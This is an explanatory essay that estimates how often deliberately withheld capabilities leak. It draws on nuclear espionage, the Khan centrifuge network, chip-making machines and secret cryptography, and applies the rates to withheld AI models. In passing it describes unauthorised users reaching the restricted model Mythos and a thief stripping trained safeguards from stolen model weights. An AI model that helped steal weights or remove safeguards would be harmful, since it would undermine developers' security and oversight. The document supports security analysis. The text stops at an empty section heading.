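# How often deliberately withheld dangerous capabilities have leaked, and what that implies for withheld AI models

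## What counts as a leak, and how a leak rate is calculated

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes judge a model too dangerous to release, and keep it to themselves or share it with a few chosen organisations. This practice is new, so estimates of how long such a model will stay withheld have to draw on older kinds of secrets. Governments, companies and scientists have tried for much longer to keep bomb designs, ciphers, pathogen methods and software exploits (code that uses a software flaw to gain control or access) secret, and many of the leaks can be dated. We can use those dates to estimate how often such secrets leak in a year. How well that rate applies to an AI model depends on how the model differs from a blueprint or a laboratory protocol.

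Two large AI developers were keeping secrets of this kind in December 2026. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies told the US government and are restricting access to their cryptographic research.

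### Holders, leaks and rediscovery

A withheld capability is a working tool, design, method or model that an organisation, called the holder, deliberately keeps from others because of the harm it could do or the advantage it gives. A laboratory method that nobody got round to publishing does not count, because nobody decided to withhold it.

A leak occurs when the capability, or a usable part of it, reaches someone the holder did not authorise, whether or not that person does any damage with it. Rediscovery, in which someone else develops the same capability without taking it from the holder, is not a leak. It ends the holder's monopoly, but better security does not prevent it. For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and that Google's laboratory DeepMind apparently had a stronger one,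 Gopher, seven months later. If Anthropic and OpenAI found any of the same cryptographic weaknesses, that would also be rediscovery.

A capability can leave its holder by five routes. An insider may carry it out, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did with documents on the American atomic bomb, which he passed to the Soviet Union; Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, discusses what the documents were worth. Outsiders may break in, which is the route of intrusion. Hackers took information about Anthropic's practices from Mercor, an AI training startup, and another group later used it to guess where Anthropic kept its restricted model Mythos, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported. Accidental publication needs no thief at all: a security lapse had earlier left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database.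 (In both of these examples the material that escaped was information about the model, and the model itself stayed where it was.)

Sometimes an authorised recipient passes the capability on. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted it on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The remaining route is recovery from a product or from observed use. Bostrom (2011) notes in *Information Hazards* that companies have long learned from rivals by taking their products apart and watching their methods. Soon after LLaMA was posted, Stanford researchers used this route to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600, by training LLaMA further on sample outputs from an OpenAI model.

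A single incident can involve more than one route. The group that gained access to Mythos relied on both the Mercor information and a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, so anyone counting leaks by route has to classify some cases by judgement.

### What the recipient gets

How much a leak matters depends heavily on what got out. A finished artefact is worth the most because the recipient can use it as it is. For AI, that artefact is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes the weights as encoding the model's core capabilities. Training a frontier model, which RAND defines as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Anderljung and colleagues point out that running one is vastly cheaper,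 so someone who copies the weights avoids nearly all of the expense. They still need suitable computing hardware, and consumer hardware is seldom enough. They could also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model and pass the result on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though a competent thief would have good reason to keep a theft secret.

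A design or recipe is less useful, since the recipient still has to build the thing. That takes materials, money, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and can't get from documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that such knowledge is crucial to weapons design and is held by people rather than contained in equations or diagrams. Dennis gives the example of the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. This is imperfect evidence, because the Livermore designers were also trying new materials and techniques, and a faithful copy might have worked.

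The size of this obstacle varies a lot. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes Iranian engineers who had the information and materials for their centrifuges but lost a number of the machines to a small assembly mistake, which probably took them weeks to find. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge generally makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early, but usually doesn't stop it. The obstacle can also shrink with time. Copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with "golden hands", but a laboratory can now buy a machine to do it. Model weights are similar to that machine, because the person who runs a model doesn't need the skill that went into training it.

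Temporary access is another case, in which someone without authorisation can use the capability only until the holder notices and cuts them off. The Mythos group had this kind of access. Its members could use the model, and still could when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in April 2026, but they did not have the weights. An intruder who used the model to find a software flaw would still know about it after losing access. Anthropic had used Mythos to find one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

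The last kind of disclosure is the bare knowledge that something is possible. Bostrom distinguishes a "data hazard", such as a blueprint or a pathogen's genetic sequence, from an "idea hazard", where the general idea is enough for a well-prepared developer to fill in the details. Even a demonstration without details can raise the odds that someone tries to repeat the achievement and succeeds. The Manhattan Project's scientists did not know that an atomic bomb could work, but everyone who has set out to build one since 1945 has known. Holders of a capability often reveal that it is possible themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in their joint statement, which also narrows the search by disclosing that the weaknesses are not in the new post-quantum standards. They had a good reason, which was to get people to move to those standards faster. Such an announcement is not a leak, because the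 knowledge is not a usable part of the capability, but it may speed up rediscovery.

### From counted leaks to a yearly rate

A base rate is the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, which a forecaster takes as a first estimate for a new case. Epidemiologists have a standard way to calculate one when they follow different people for different lengths of time. They divide the number of new cases of a disease by the total time that everyone spent under observation and free of it, a quantity that Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* calls person-time. For secrets, the event is a leak and the unit of time is the holder-year, meaning one holder keeping a capability for one year:

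r = number of leaks ÷ number of holder-years

The denominator of a leak rate should follow the rule in Rothman (2002), *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, and contain all the time during which the event could have happened and would have been counted. In an imaginary group of five holders, one suffers a leak after 3 years and another after 7, a third releases its capability after 5 years, and two are still withholding theirs after 10 and 15 years. Together they supply 40 holder-years and 2 leaks, so r = 2/40 = 0.05 leaks per holder-year. Leaving out the three holders without a leak would remove 30 of those years and give a rate of 0.2, which is four times too high.

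A rate is not yet a probability. To get the chance of a leak within t years, cut the period into m short steps. In each step the chance of a leak is about rt/m, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt/m) multiplied by itself m times. As the steps get shorter this product approaches exp(−rt), and the chance of at least one leak is

P(leak within t years) = 1 − exp(−rt)

With r = 0.05 and t = 5, this gives 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22%. The half-life, the time by which the chance of a leak reaches one half, is ln 2 / r, here about 14 years. The average wait is 1/r, or 20 years, which is longer than the half-life because a few secrets last a very long time. Multiplying the rate by the time is a reasonable approximation for small risks, up to about 20% according to Rothman. It gives 25% instead of 22% for the five-year case, but 100% instead of 63% over 20 years.

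Two leaks are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95% limits for a count of two range from about 0.006 to 0.18 leaks a year, which corresponds to a 3% to 59% chance of at least one leak in five years.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant, so that a secret in its tenth year is as likely to leak as one in its first. This is often doubtful, because a holder may hire more people or attract more determined thieves. Bostrom also suggests that secrets may leak faster the further ahead of its rivals a holder gets. When the rate changes, rt must be replaced by the integral of the rate from 0 to t. The physicist David Robert Grimes used the constant-rate formula to model how long conspiracies survive in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), but mistakenly applied it to conspiracies of changing size as well. He used the integral for those in a *Correction*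 (2016) published a few weeks later.

### More than one holder

Often several organisations hold the same capability, and a leak from any of them is enough. Let p be the chance that one holder suffers a leak in a given period. If the n holders are independent and equally secure, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same expression, where n is the number of people who know a secret. Substituting p = 1 − exp(−rt) gives 1 − exp(−nrt), so five holders run the same risk in one year as one holder runs in five years. At the example's rate of 0.05, the chances are as follows.

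| Holders | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22% | 39% | 14 years |
| 2 | 10% | 39% | 63% | 7 years |
| 5 | 22% | 71% | 92% | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 39% | 92% | 99% | 1.4 years |

Authorising other organisations to use a capability adds to the risk in much the same way. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and that each addition made a leak more likely. If, for illustration, each company had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 40 companies would be 33%.

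The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that leaks at different developers are independent. Two developers that use the same contractor, or that interest the same foreign intelligence service, will tend to have leaks together. If the risk at each developer is unchanged, this makes at least one leak less likely than the formula gives, and several at once more likely.

### Why famous leaks are not enough

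A leak rate cannot be calculated from a list of well-known leaks without a denominator. Ten leaks in 50 holder-years make a rate of 0.2 and a five-year chance of 63%, while ten leaks in 5,000 holder-years make a rate of 0.002 and a five-year chance of 1%. Grimes's 2016 estimate has this problem because it is based on three scandals that had all come to light, including the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency that its contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Such an estimate leaves out secrets that held. Even a collection that tries to include them will underrepresent secrets nobody has heard of, and it can record only a minimum duration for those still being kept.

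Comparing a bomb design with an AI model requires four facts about each case: the holding time, the route, what got out, and what the recipient could do with it and how soon. The holding time runs from when the capability first existed until it leaked, someone rediscovered it or the holder released it. In LLaMA's case, an authorised recipient leaked a finished model that anyone with suitable hardware could run at once. Its holding time is uncertain, because the well-known figure of one week counts from Meta's announcement, and Meta must have had the model for some time before that.

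## Nuclear and other export-controlled designs since 1939

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of withheld designs, and scientists began it before any government had a bomb project. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes the physicist Enrico Fermi as saying that physicists, not generals or security officers, started nuclear secrecy, and that Leo Szilard was mostly responsible.

### The physicists' embargo, 1939–40

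Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If atoms released particles as they broke up, and those particles broke up more atoms, the process could sustain itself and might cause an explosion. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His colleagues thought such secrecy was alien to science, and the reactions he was then considering would not have worked.

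The discovery in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium atoms made the proposal urgent, since a chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was likely to look for these neutrons, and raised the possibility of secrecy. Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons, and the French group published its results. The Columbia group had already sent its papers to a journal but asked the editor to delay them, a decision in which Fermi reluctantly deferred to the majority.

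Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each nucleus released when it split, and Szilard's friends tried to withhold that number. On 31 March they cabled Paris, proposing that journals accept papers, to protect each team's claim to be first, but delay printing them. Leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington supported the plan. About a week later Joliot replied, "my opinion is to publish now". His team's estimate appeared on 22 April.

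He refused partly because he disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. He also needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power, and he did not believe that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. There was also a misunderstanding. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter that an American journal had already printed. Weart, who had the participants' papers, traces it to a news release that wrongly stated that the Washington laboratory had beaten the French to their discovery.

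The number therefore stayed secret for about five weeks after the Columbia group first estimated it, until others rediscovered it. The rediscovery quickly led scientists in Germany to write to two ministries about the military possibilities, and in Britain it convinced the physicist George Thomson to warn his government.

A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, was more successful. Szilard withheld his own long paper on nuclear reactors, then suggested withholding a measurement by Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon was the only practical candidate. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked him not to publish the result. German scientists made their own measurement incorrectly later that year and abandoned carbon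 for heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it.

This is the best case for withholding in the early record, but its success also depended on a German measurement error. Fermi's silence left that error uncorrected, and would have gained very little if the measurement had been right. The secret held against Germany for the whole war, about five years, until the American government published the conclusion in August 1945.

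The embargo was weakest when scientists did not know their work was sensitive. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element suitable for bombs. Weeks later two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process he had described, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a voluntary scheme in which a committee reviewed fission papers before publication, and American journals soon stopped printing sensitive ones. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the researcher Katja Grace's view that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. That seems fair for 1939 but a little harsh for 1940, when the review committee was set up.

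### Espionage and the Soviet bomb, 1941–49

Britain was the first country to conclude that an atomic bomb could be built during the war, in a July 1941 report by a committee of physicists code-named MAUD. A Soviet agent in London got the report to Moscow three months later, in October, the same month President Roosevelt heard about it from his chief science adviser. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet programme, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing at first because the German army was approaching and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. The report went unused for a year, until Igor Kurchatov, the physicist Stalin chose to lead a small bomb project, first saw it in about November 1942.

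The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had larger leaks. Klaus Fuchs joined it as a member of the British delegation. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, criticised the Americans for accepting Britain's assurances about him without further inquiry. His case is therefore partly a leak by an authorised recipient. He worked on uranium enrichment in New York and, from August 1944, on the bomb itself at the Los Alamos laboratory. Carnegie Corporation (1995), summarising Holloway's book, reports that he gave the Soviets a sketch of the bomb and its components. Theodore Hall, a physicist who offered his services to the Soviet Union at 19, also supplied the design, independently of Fuchs. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches of the parts he worked on.

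Having two sources for the same bomb design helped the Soviet Union because it could check each against the other. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that the Soviet project's leaders had reason to fear execution if their first test failed, and needed to know that the design was not American disinformation. In all, spies sent about 10,000 pages of technical material, although they made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's workforce.

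The project's security officers opened mail and listened to telephone calls, but they caught no spy at Los Alamos, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). Anyone counting the laboratory's leaks in 1949 would have found none. The joint committee's 1951 list included Fuchs and Greenglass but not Hall. American codebreakers had identified Hall from Soviet cables, which the government would not reveal in court, and the public learned about him in 1995. A fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, was not publicly known until historians named him in 2019, and *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) finds no evidence of exactly what he stole. A leak can take seven decades to become public, so recent secrets that seem to have been kept deserve less confidence than old ones.

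The United States also deliberately released a good deal of information. The Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, came out within days of the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, with President Truman's personal approval. Wellerstein (2017) distinguishes two motives. The scientists who proposed the report thought citizens needed basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, wanted to show some 500,000 former workers what they could talk about, since anything not in the report was still secret. Officials also expected the Soviets to obtain most of the contents anyway.

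Groves's rules allowed the Smyth Report to include only information that was already known, fairly obvious or of no real bearing on making bombs. The rules kept technical details out of the report, but it still revealed the outline of the project, including its scale and the methods that had worked. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, thinks that Groves's critics were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems and as a primer for thousands of recruits. They also read it closely. When the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation in 1948, he found a sentence about reactor trouble that the Americans had cut from their second edition.

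On 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb copied from the American plutonium design. Estimates of how much time the spies saved it vary. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs saved it between one and two years, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). The joint committee thought that Fuchs, Greenglass and two others had together saved it at least 18 months. Holloway estimated in 1994 that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies a saving of two to three years.

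The two American estimates predate Western access to Soviet records, and one of the committee's arguments now looks wrong. It reasoned that the United States had built three kinds of enrichment plant to find the best, and that Fuchs had spared the Soviets from building the other two. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union pursued every path anyway and had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously, though he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. A stolen design also saves time only if the design work would otherwise have finished last, and for much of this period the Soviet project was short of material. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but in 1945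 his country did not know where it would get uranium, and a fault later closed its first production reactor for a year.

Even so, one of Fuchs's reports probably saved the Soviets time. It described a property of plutonium that the bomb's designers had to allow for, and which the Soviets could not have measured themselves because they had no plutonium. Without the report, they would presumably have discovered the problem only when their reactors were running, and would have had to redesign the bomb while the plutonium sat unused.

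Hardly anyone disputes that the Soviet Union would eventually have built a bomb on its own. Before the German invasion of 1941, two Soviet physicists used a paper that Rudolf Peierls had openly published in Britain to calculate that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium. Zhang concludes in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* that the country could have done all the research alone with more time and resources. But getting the bomb two years earlier may have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to it in 1950, partly because he believed that his bomb would deter the Americans.

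### Rediscovery from open sources

The decisive idea behind the hydrogen bomb seems not to have leaked. American designers found it in 1951, and the United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its equivalent in November 1955. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists came to the idea themselves, and cites a November 1955 letter in which the Soviet project's leaders told their government they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it. They did know from fallout that the Americans had powerful bombs, which helped them by showing that such bombs were possible.

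Unaided rediscovery thus took the Soviet Union about three years from the American test, slightly less than the four it had needed to copy the fission bomb with the design in hand. The comparison does not show that the earlier leak was useless, because by 1952 the country had mines, reactors and a weapons laboratory, whereas in 1945 it had almost nothing. But it does suggest that much of the first four years went on building industry rather than working out ideas.

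In 1964, the American government began testing whether physicists could rediscover how to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. In the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next, the weapons laboratory at Livermore gave the task to three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. They could describe an experiment they wanted to run, and weapons staff would tell them the likely result. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design, and laboratory staff later told them that it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

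Secrecy therefore protected the basic design from a competent and determined physicist for about two decades at most, even without theft. However, the simulated experiments avoided the accidents and delays of real ones, and nobody had to obtain plutonium or build anything. Such exercises also do not always succeed. In *Secrets*, Bernstein recalls a 1970s Princeton undergraduate who became famous for an atomic bomb design that the physicist Hans Bethe dismissed as worthless.

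Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, worked out the general principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article in 1979, but in March the government obtained a court order stopping it. During the case, a researcher found that the public shelves of the Los Alamos library held weapons reports that officials had declassified by mistake. In September a newspaper published a letter by another amateur containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

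By then the principle was 28 years old, and the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs. Readers learned from the court case that Morland was broadly right, which they could not have known from the article alone, but no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. Only countries with a fission bomb and a large nuclear industry could use the idea, and those few countries had other ways of finding it.

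### The Khan network, 1972–2004

Uranium enrichment separates the kind of uranium that bombs need from the much more common kind that they can't use, and it is usually the harder part of making a bomb. Modern plants do it with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. The best-known centrifuge design had already leaked once. According to Bernstein, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe developed it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union after 1946. The Soviets released him in 1956, and at a meeting in the Netherlands the next year he realised that his machine was far better than anything on display. He had brought no drawings with him, but by 1960 he had rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia.

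Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later developed centrifuges for enriching uranium through a joint company, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined one of its Dutch subcontractors in 1972. In late 1974, a few months after India's first nuclear test, his employer had him translate German documents on the most advanced design. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of which European firms made the parts. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls him the most significant nuclear spy outside the Manhattan Project and attributes his spying to nationalism.

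Khan took charge of a new enrichment laboratory in 1976. Pakistan first enriched a little uranium in 1978, was making weapons-grade material by the mid-1980s, and tested bombs in 1998. The list of suppliers was perhaps as valuable as the drawings, because Pakistan could not make many of the components and bought them, often from firms that also supplied Urenco.

Khan and a group of foreign businessmen then sold the technology on. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings and sample parts from 1987 and many more components in the 1990s. North Korea received centrifuges from about the late 1990s. Pakistan's government maintained that Khan had acted without its authority, which many outsiders doubt, particularly in the North Korean case. If the government did approve a transfer, that transfer was not a leak from Pakistan, though it still resulted from the leak from Urenco. The original holder of a secret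 cannot control how carefully each new recipient keeps it.

Libya was Khan's most ambitious customer. From 1997 it bought complete centrifuges and parts for many more, and it ordered 10,000 of an advanced type. In late 2001 or early 2002 it also received documents, some of them in Chinese, on how to build a warhead of a design that China had tested in the 1960s. China had apparently given the design to Pakistan, so an authorised recipient had lost control of it. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli, and in December Libya renounced the programme and let inspectors in. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

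Investigators later found electronic drawings of a smaller, more modern warhead on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers who had supplied the network. These files were harder to contain than paper documents because nobody could establish how many copies existed. The Swiss government announced in 2008 that it had destroyed them, but more copies then turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive.

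Libya never ran a working plant. Its largest completed set of linked centrifuges had nine machines, whereas a plant making bomb material needs thousands, and Libya told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had never fed uranium into them. One reason was that the network delivered many advanced machines without rotors, the spinning parts that are hardest to make, and Libya had too little precision industry to make its own. In 2002 Libya also dismantled its equipment and moved it for secrecy. A more basic problem was the shortage of skilled people. A foreign engineer had worked on centrifuges in Libya for about a decade before 1992 without producing one that ran, and the government told the agency that it had nobody competent to evaluate the warhead documents.

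Lack of time could also explain Libya's failure. Libya gave up six years after its first order, with shipments still on the way, and Iran had not built a plant six years after its first purchase either. Libya might have succeeded with another decade. Still, its record shows that designs and money are not enough to build a bomb quickly.

### A present-day comparison: chip-making machines

The machines that print the most advanced computer chips are about as hard to copy as anything in civilian industry. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes those that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. Employees have taken related secrets several times. In 2018 a California jury found that a start-up founded by former employees had stolen ASML's software, and in 2023 the company disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical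 data. (Departing employees also figure in thefts of AI trade secrets.)

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team at a Shenzhen laboratory, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year using parts from older machines. The prototype generated the required light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019, so even 2030 would be considerably faster. It is impossible to say how much of the difference would be due to leaked knowledge, because China has also spent heavily on its own research.

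### Are leaked designs nearly worthless without tacit knowledge?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons designers hold much of their knowledge in their heads. A stronger claim would be that stolen designs are almost useless without the people who made them. Libya fits this claim well, and so does an episode from the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept that turned out to be a dead end. The Soviet leadership set up two groups, only one of which saw the concept. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, devised the hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested first, in 1953.

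The Soviet fission bomb and Pakistan's centrifuge programme, however, contradict the stronger claim. In both cases people who, apart from Khan, had never worked in the original programme turned documents into working equipment. If the usual estimates are roughly right, the Soviet Union saved one to three years out of a possible six or seven. There is no comparable estimate for Pakistan, but it enriched uranium within three years of Khan's return, and it probably could not have developed a modern centrifuge from nothing in that time.

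In all these cases, the value of a leak depended on what the recipient could already do. Holloway makes this point about the Soviet physicists, who could use the intelligence because they were so advanced. This also limits how much a leak can help, since people who can use a stolen design can usually produce their own eventually. Leaks probably help most when a country has trained engineers but is many years behind, as Pakistan was.

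Tacit knowledge can also leak, provided that someone who has it moves. Zippe left the Soviet Union with a centrifuge design in his memory, and the Shenzhen laboratory hired people who had built the original machines. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada, fled east in 1950. The joint committee had no proof that he had ever spied, but ranked him the second most damaging of its four betrayers, partly because the Soviets now had the man himself. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes, however, that the Soviets never fully trusted some of the spies who moved there, and so got less out of them than they might have.

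### From leak to use

| What leaked | Recipient | Leak | First working result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design | Soviet Union | 1945 | Test in 1949 | 4 years |
| Soviet centrifuge know-how | United States | 1956 | Working machine by 1960 | 4 years or less |
| Urenco centrifuge designs | Pakistan | 1974–75 | Some enriched uranium in 1978 | About 3 years |
| Centrifuge designs and parts | Iran | From 1987 | Announced enrichment in 2006 | 19 years |
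| Centrifuges | North Korea | From about the late 1990s | Showed visitors a plant in 2010 | At most about 12 years |
| Centrifuge designs and parts | Libya | From 1997 | None by the end of 2003 | Over 6 years |

The delays range from about 3 to 19 years, even though five of the six recipients had versions of the same machine. They vary partly because they measure different results, and a few grams of enriched uranium are much easier to produce than a bomb. Iran's delay also includes a suspension under diplomatic pressure, and North Korea's plant may have been running for some time before outsiders saw it. The quickest recipients had governments that badly wanted the result, along with a first-rate scientific community or someone who had worked on the machine.

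By comparison, the secrets themselves leaked quickly. The MAUD report stayed secret for three months and the plutonium bomb's design for less than a year, so most of the time between an invention and its use by a rival came after the leak. The original holder then had years to react if it knew about the leak, but in the Soviet case it did not. Rivals spent nearly all of those years finding material, making parts and learning to run the equipment. A rival that stole an AI training method would still have much work of that kind to do, but one that copied model weights would have very little.

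## Secret ciphers and source code since 1969

A competent programmer who obtains a cipher or a program can study it, run it or build it into something else with an ordinary computer, whereas a stolen centrifuge drawing was useful only to a state with factories and engineers. In that respect, ciphers and source code (the human-readable text of a program) resemble model weights more closely than nuclear designs do. Some of these secrets stayed inside an organisation, while others were contained in products that anyone could buy.

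### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that supplying these keys was difficult for the armed forces. Like everyone else, he thought a shared secret was unavoidable, until he came across a wartime report from the American company Bell Telephone. It proposed that the recipient of a call add noise to the line and subtract it at his end, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise even though the two parties had agreed on nothing beforehand. Ellis realised that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. In a secret report of January 1970, he proved that ordinary ciphers could, in principle, work the same way.

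He had no practical method, and his colleagues looked for one for over three years. Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist who had joined the agency about six weeks earlier, found one overnight in 1973. In his scheme the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out the product N. The sender raises the message M to the power N and transmits the remainder after division by N:

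C = M^N mod N

Anyone who knows the primes P and Q can easily reverse this step, but computing them from N is impractical if they are large enough. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon devised a different method. He later devised a simpler one but did not write it up until August 1976.

GCHQ told its allies about the idea but never used it. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it would have needed special hardware, which was too expensive for something meant to save money.

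In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea at a public conference, still without a working method. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the reaction inside the two agencies. Ellis wrote a classified assessment in July, judging that the Stanford pair had little idea how to make it work. A month later Diffie and Hellman found a way, which was essentially Williamson's simpler method. On 15 October an NSA official recorded that the secret was now public. The following April three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology circulated the RSA algorithm, which includes Cocks's scheme as a special case. Cocks learned about RSA from *Scientific American*.

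The idea had therefore stayed secret for nearly six and a half years, and Cocks's method for just under three and a half. There is no sign that either leaked, and Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ did not acknowledge its work until December 1997, two decades after the methods had become public, but by then people outside the agency had heard of it. In 1982 Diffie asked Ellis in a Cheltenham pub how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis replied that it was Diffie who had done that.

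Britain probably gained little from the secrecy. Cocks admits he did not foresee where the technology would go, and the commercial internet that made the idea valuable did not yet exist. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) credited the method's later importance to academic and industrial work as well as the agency's own. He also conceded that GCHQ had not been "instinctively keen to share" with outside academics.

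### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM had a more useful secret, a powerful way of breaking ciphers now called differential cryptanalysis. In the early 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that the United States adopted in 1977 as its Data Encryption Standard (DES). Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they had known about the technique by 1974.

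The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. He can therefore predict how the difference will probably change from one round of scrambling to the next. A pair that comes out with the predicted difference reveals something about the key. IBM's designers chose the tables inside DES to make such predictions unreliable, so the attack on the full cipher needs more than 100 trillion chosen messages, which the attacker must get the target's machine to encrypt.

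IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, it decided that publishing the reasons would reveal its attack technique, which worked against many other ciphers, and so weaken an American advantage. Because IBM kept the reasons secret, many people suspected that the cipher contained a trapdoor. Outsiders worked out several of the design rules by studying the published tables, but the attack technique remained unknown in the open literature.

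Public researchers developed differential cryptanalysis step by step. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher, and in 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) then described an attack that took a few minutes on a personal computer to break a version of DES with eight rounds instead of the full sixteen.

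The secret had lasted about 16 years, with at least two holders and no known leak. One possible reason it lasted longer than GCHQ's is that very few academics worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and they had public-key methods to explore first.

### Ciphers inside products

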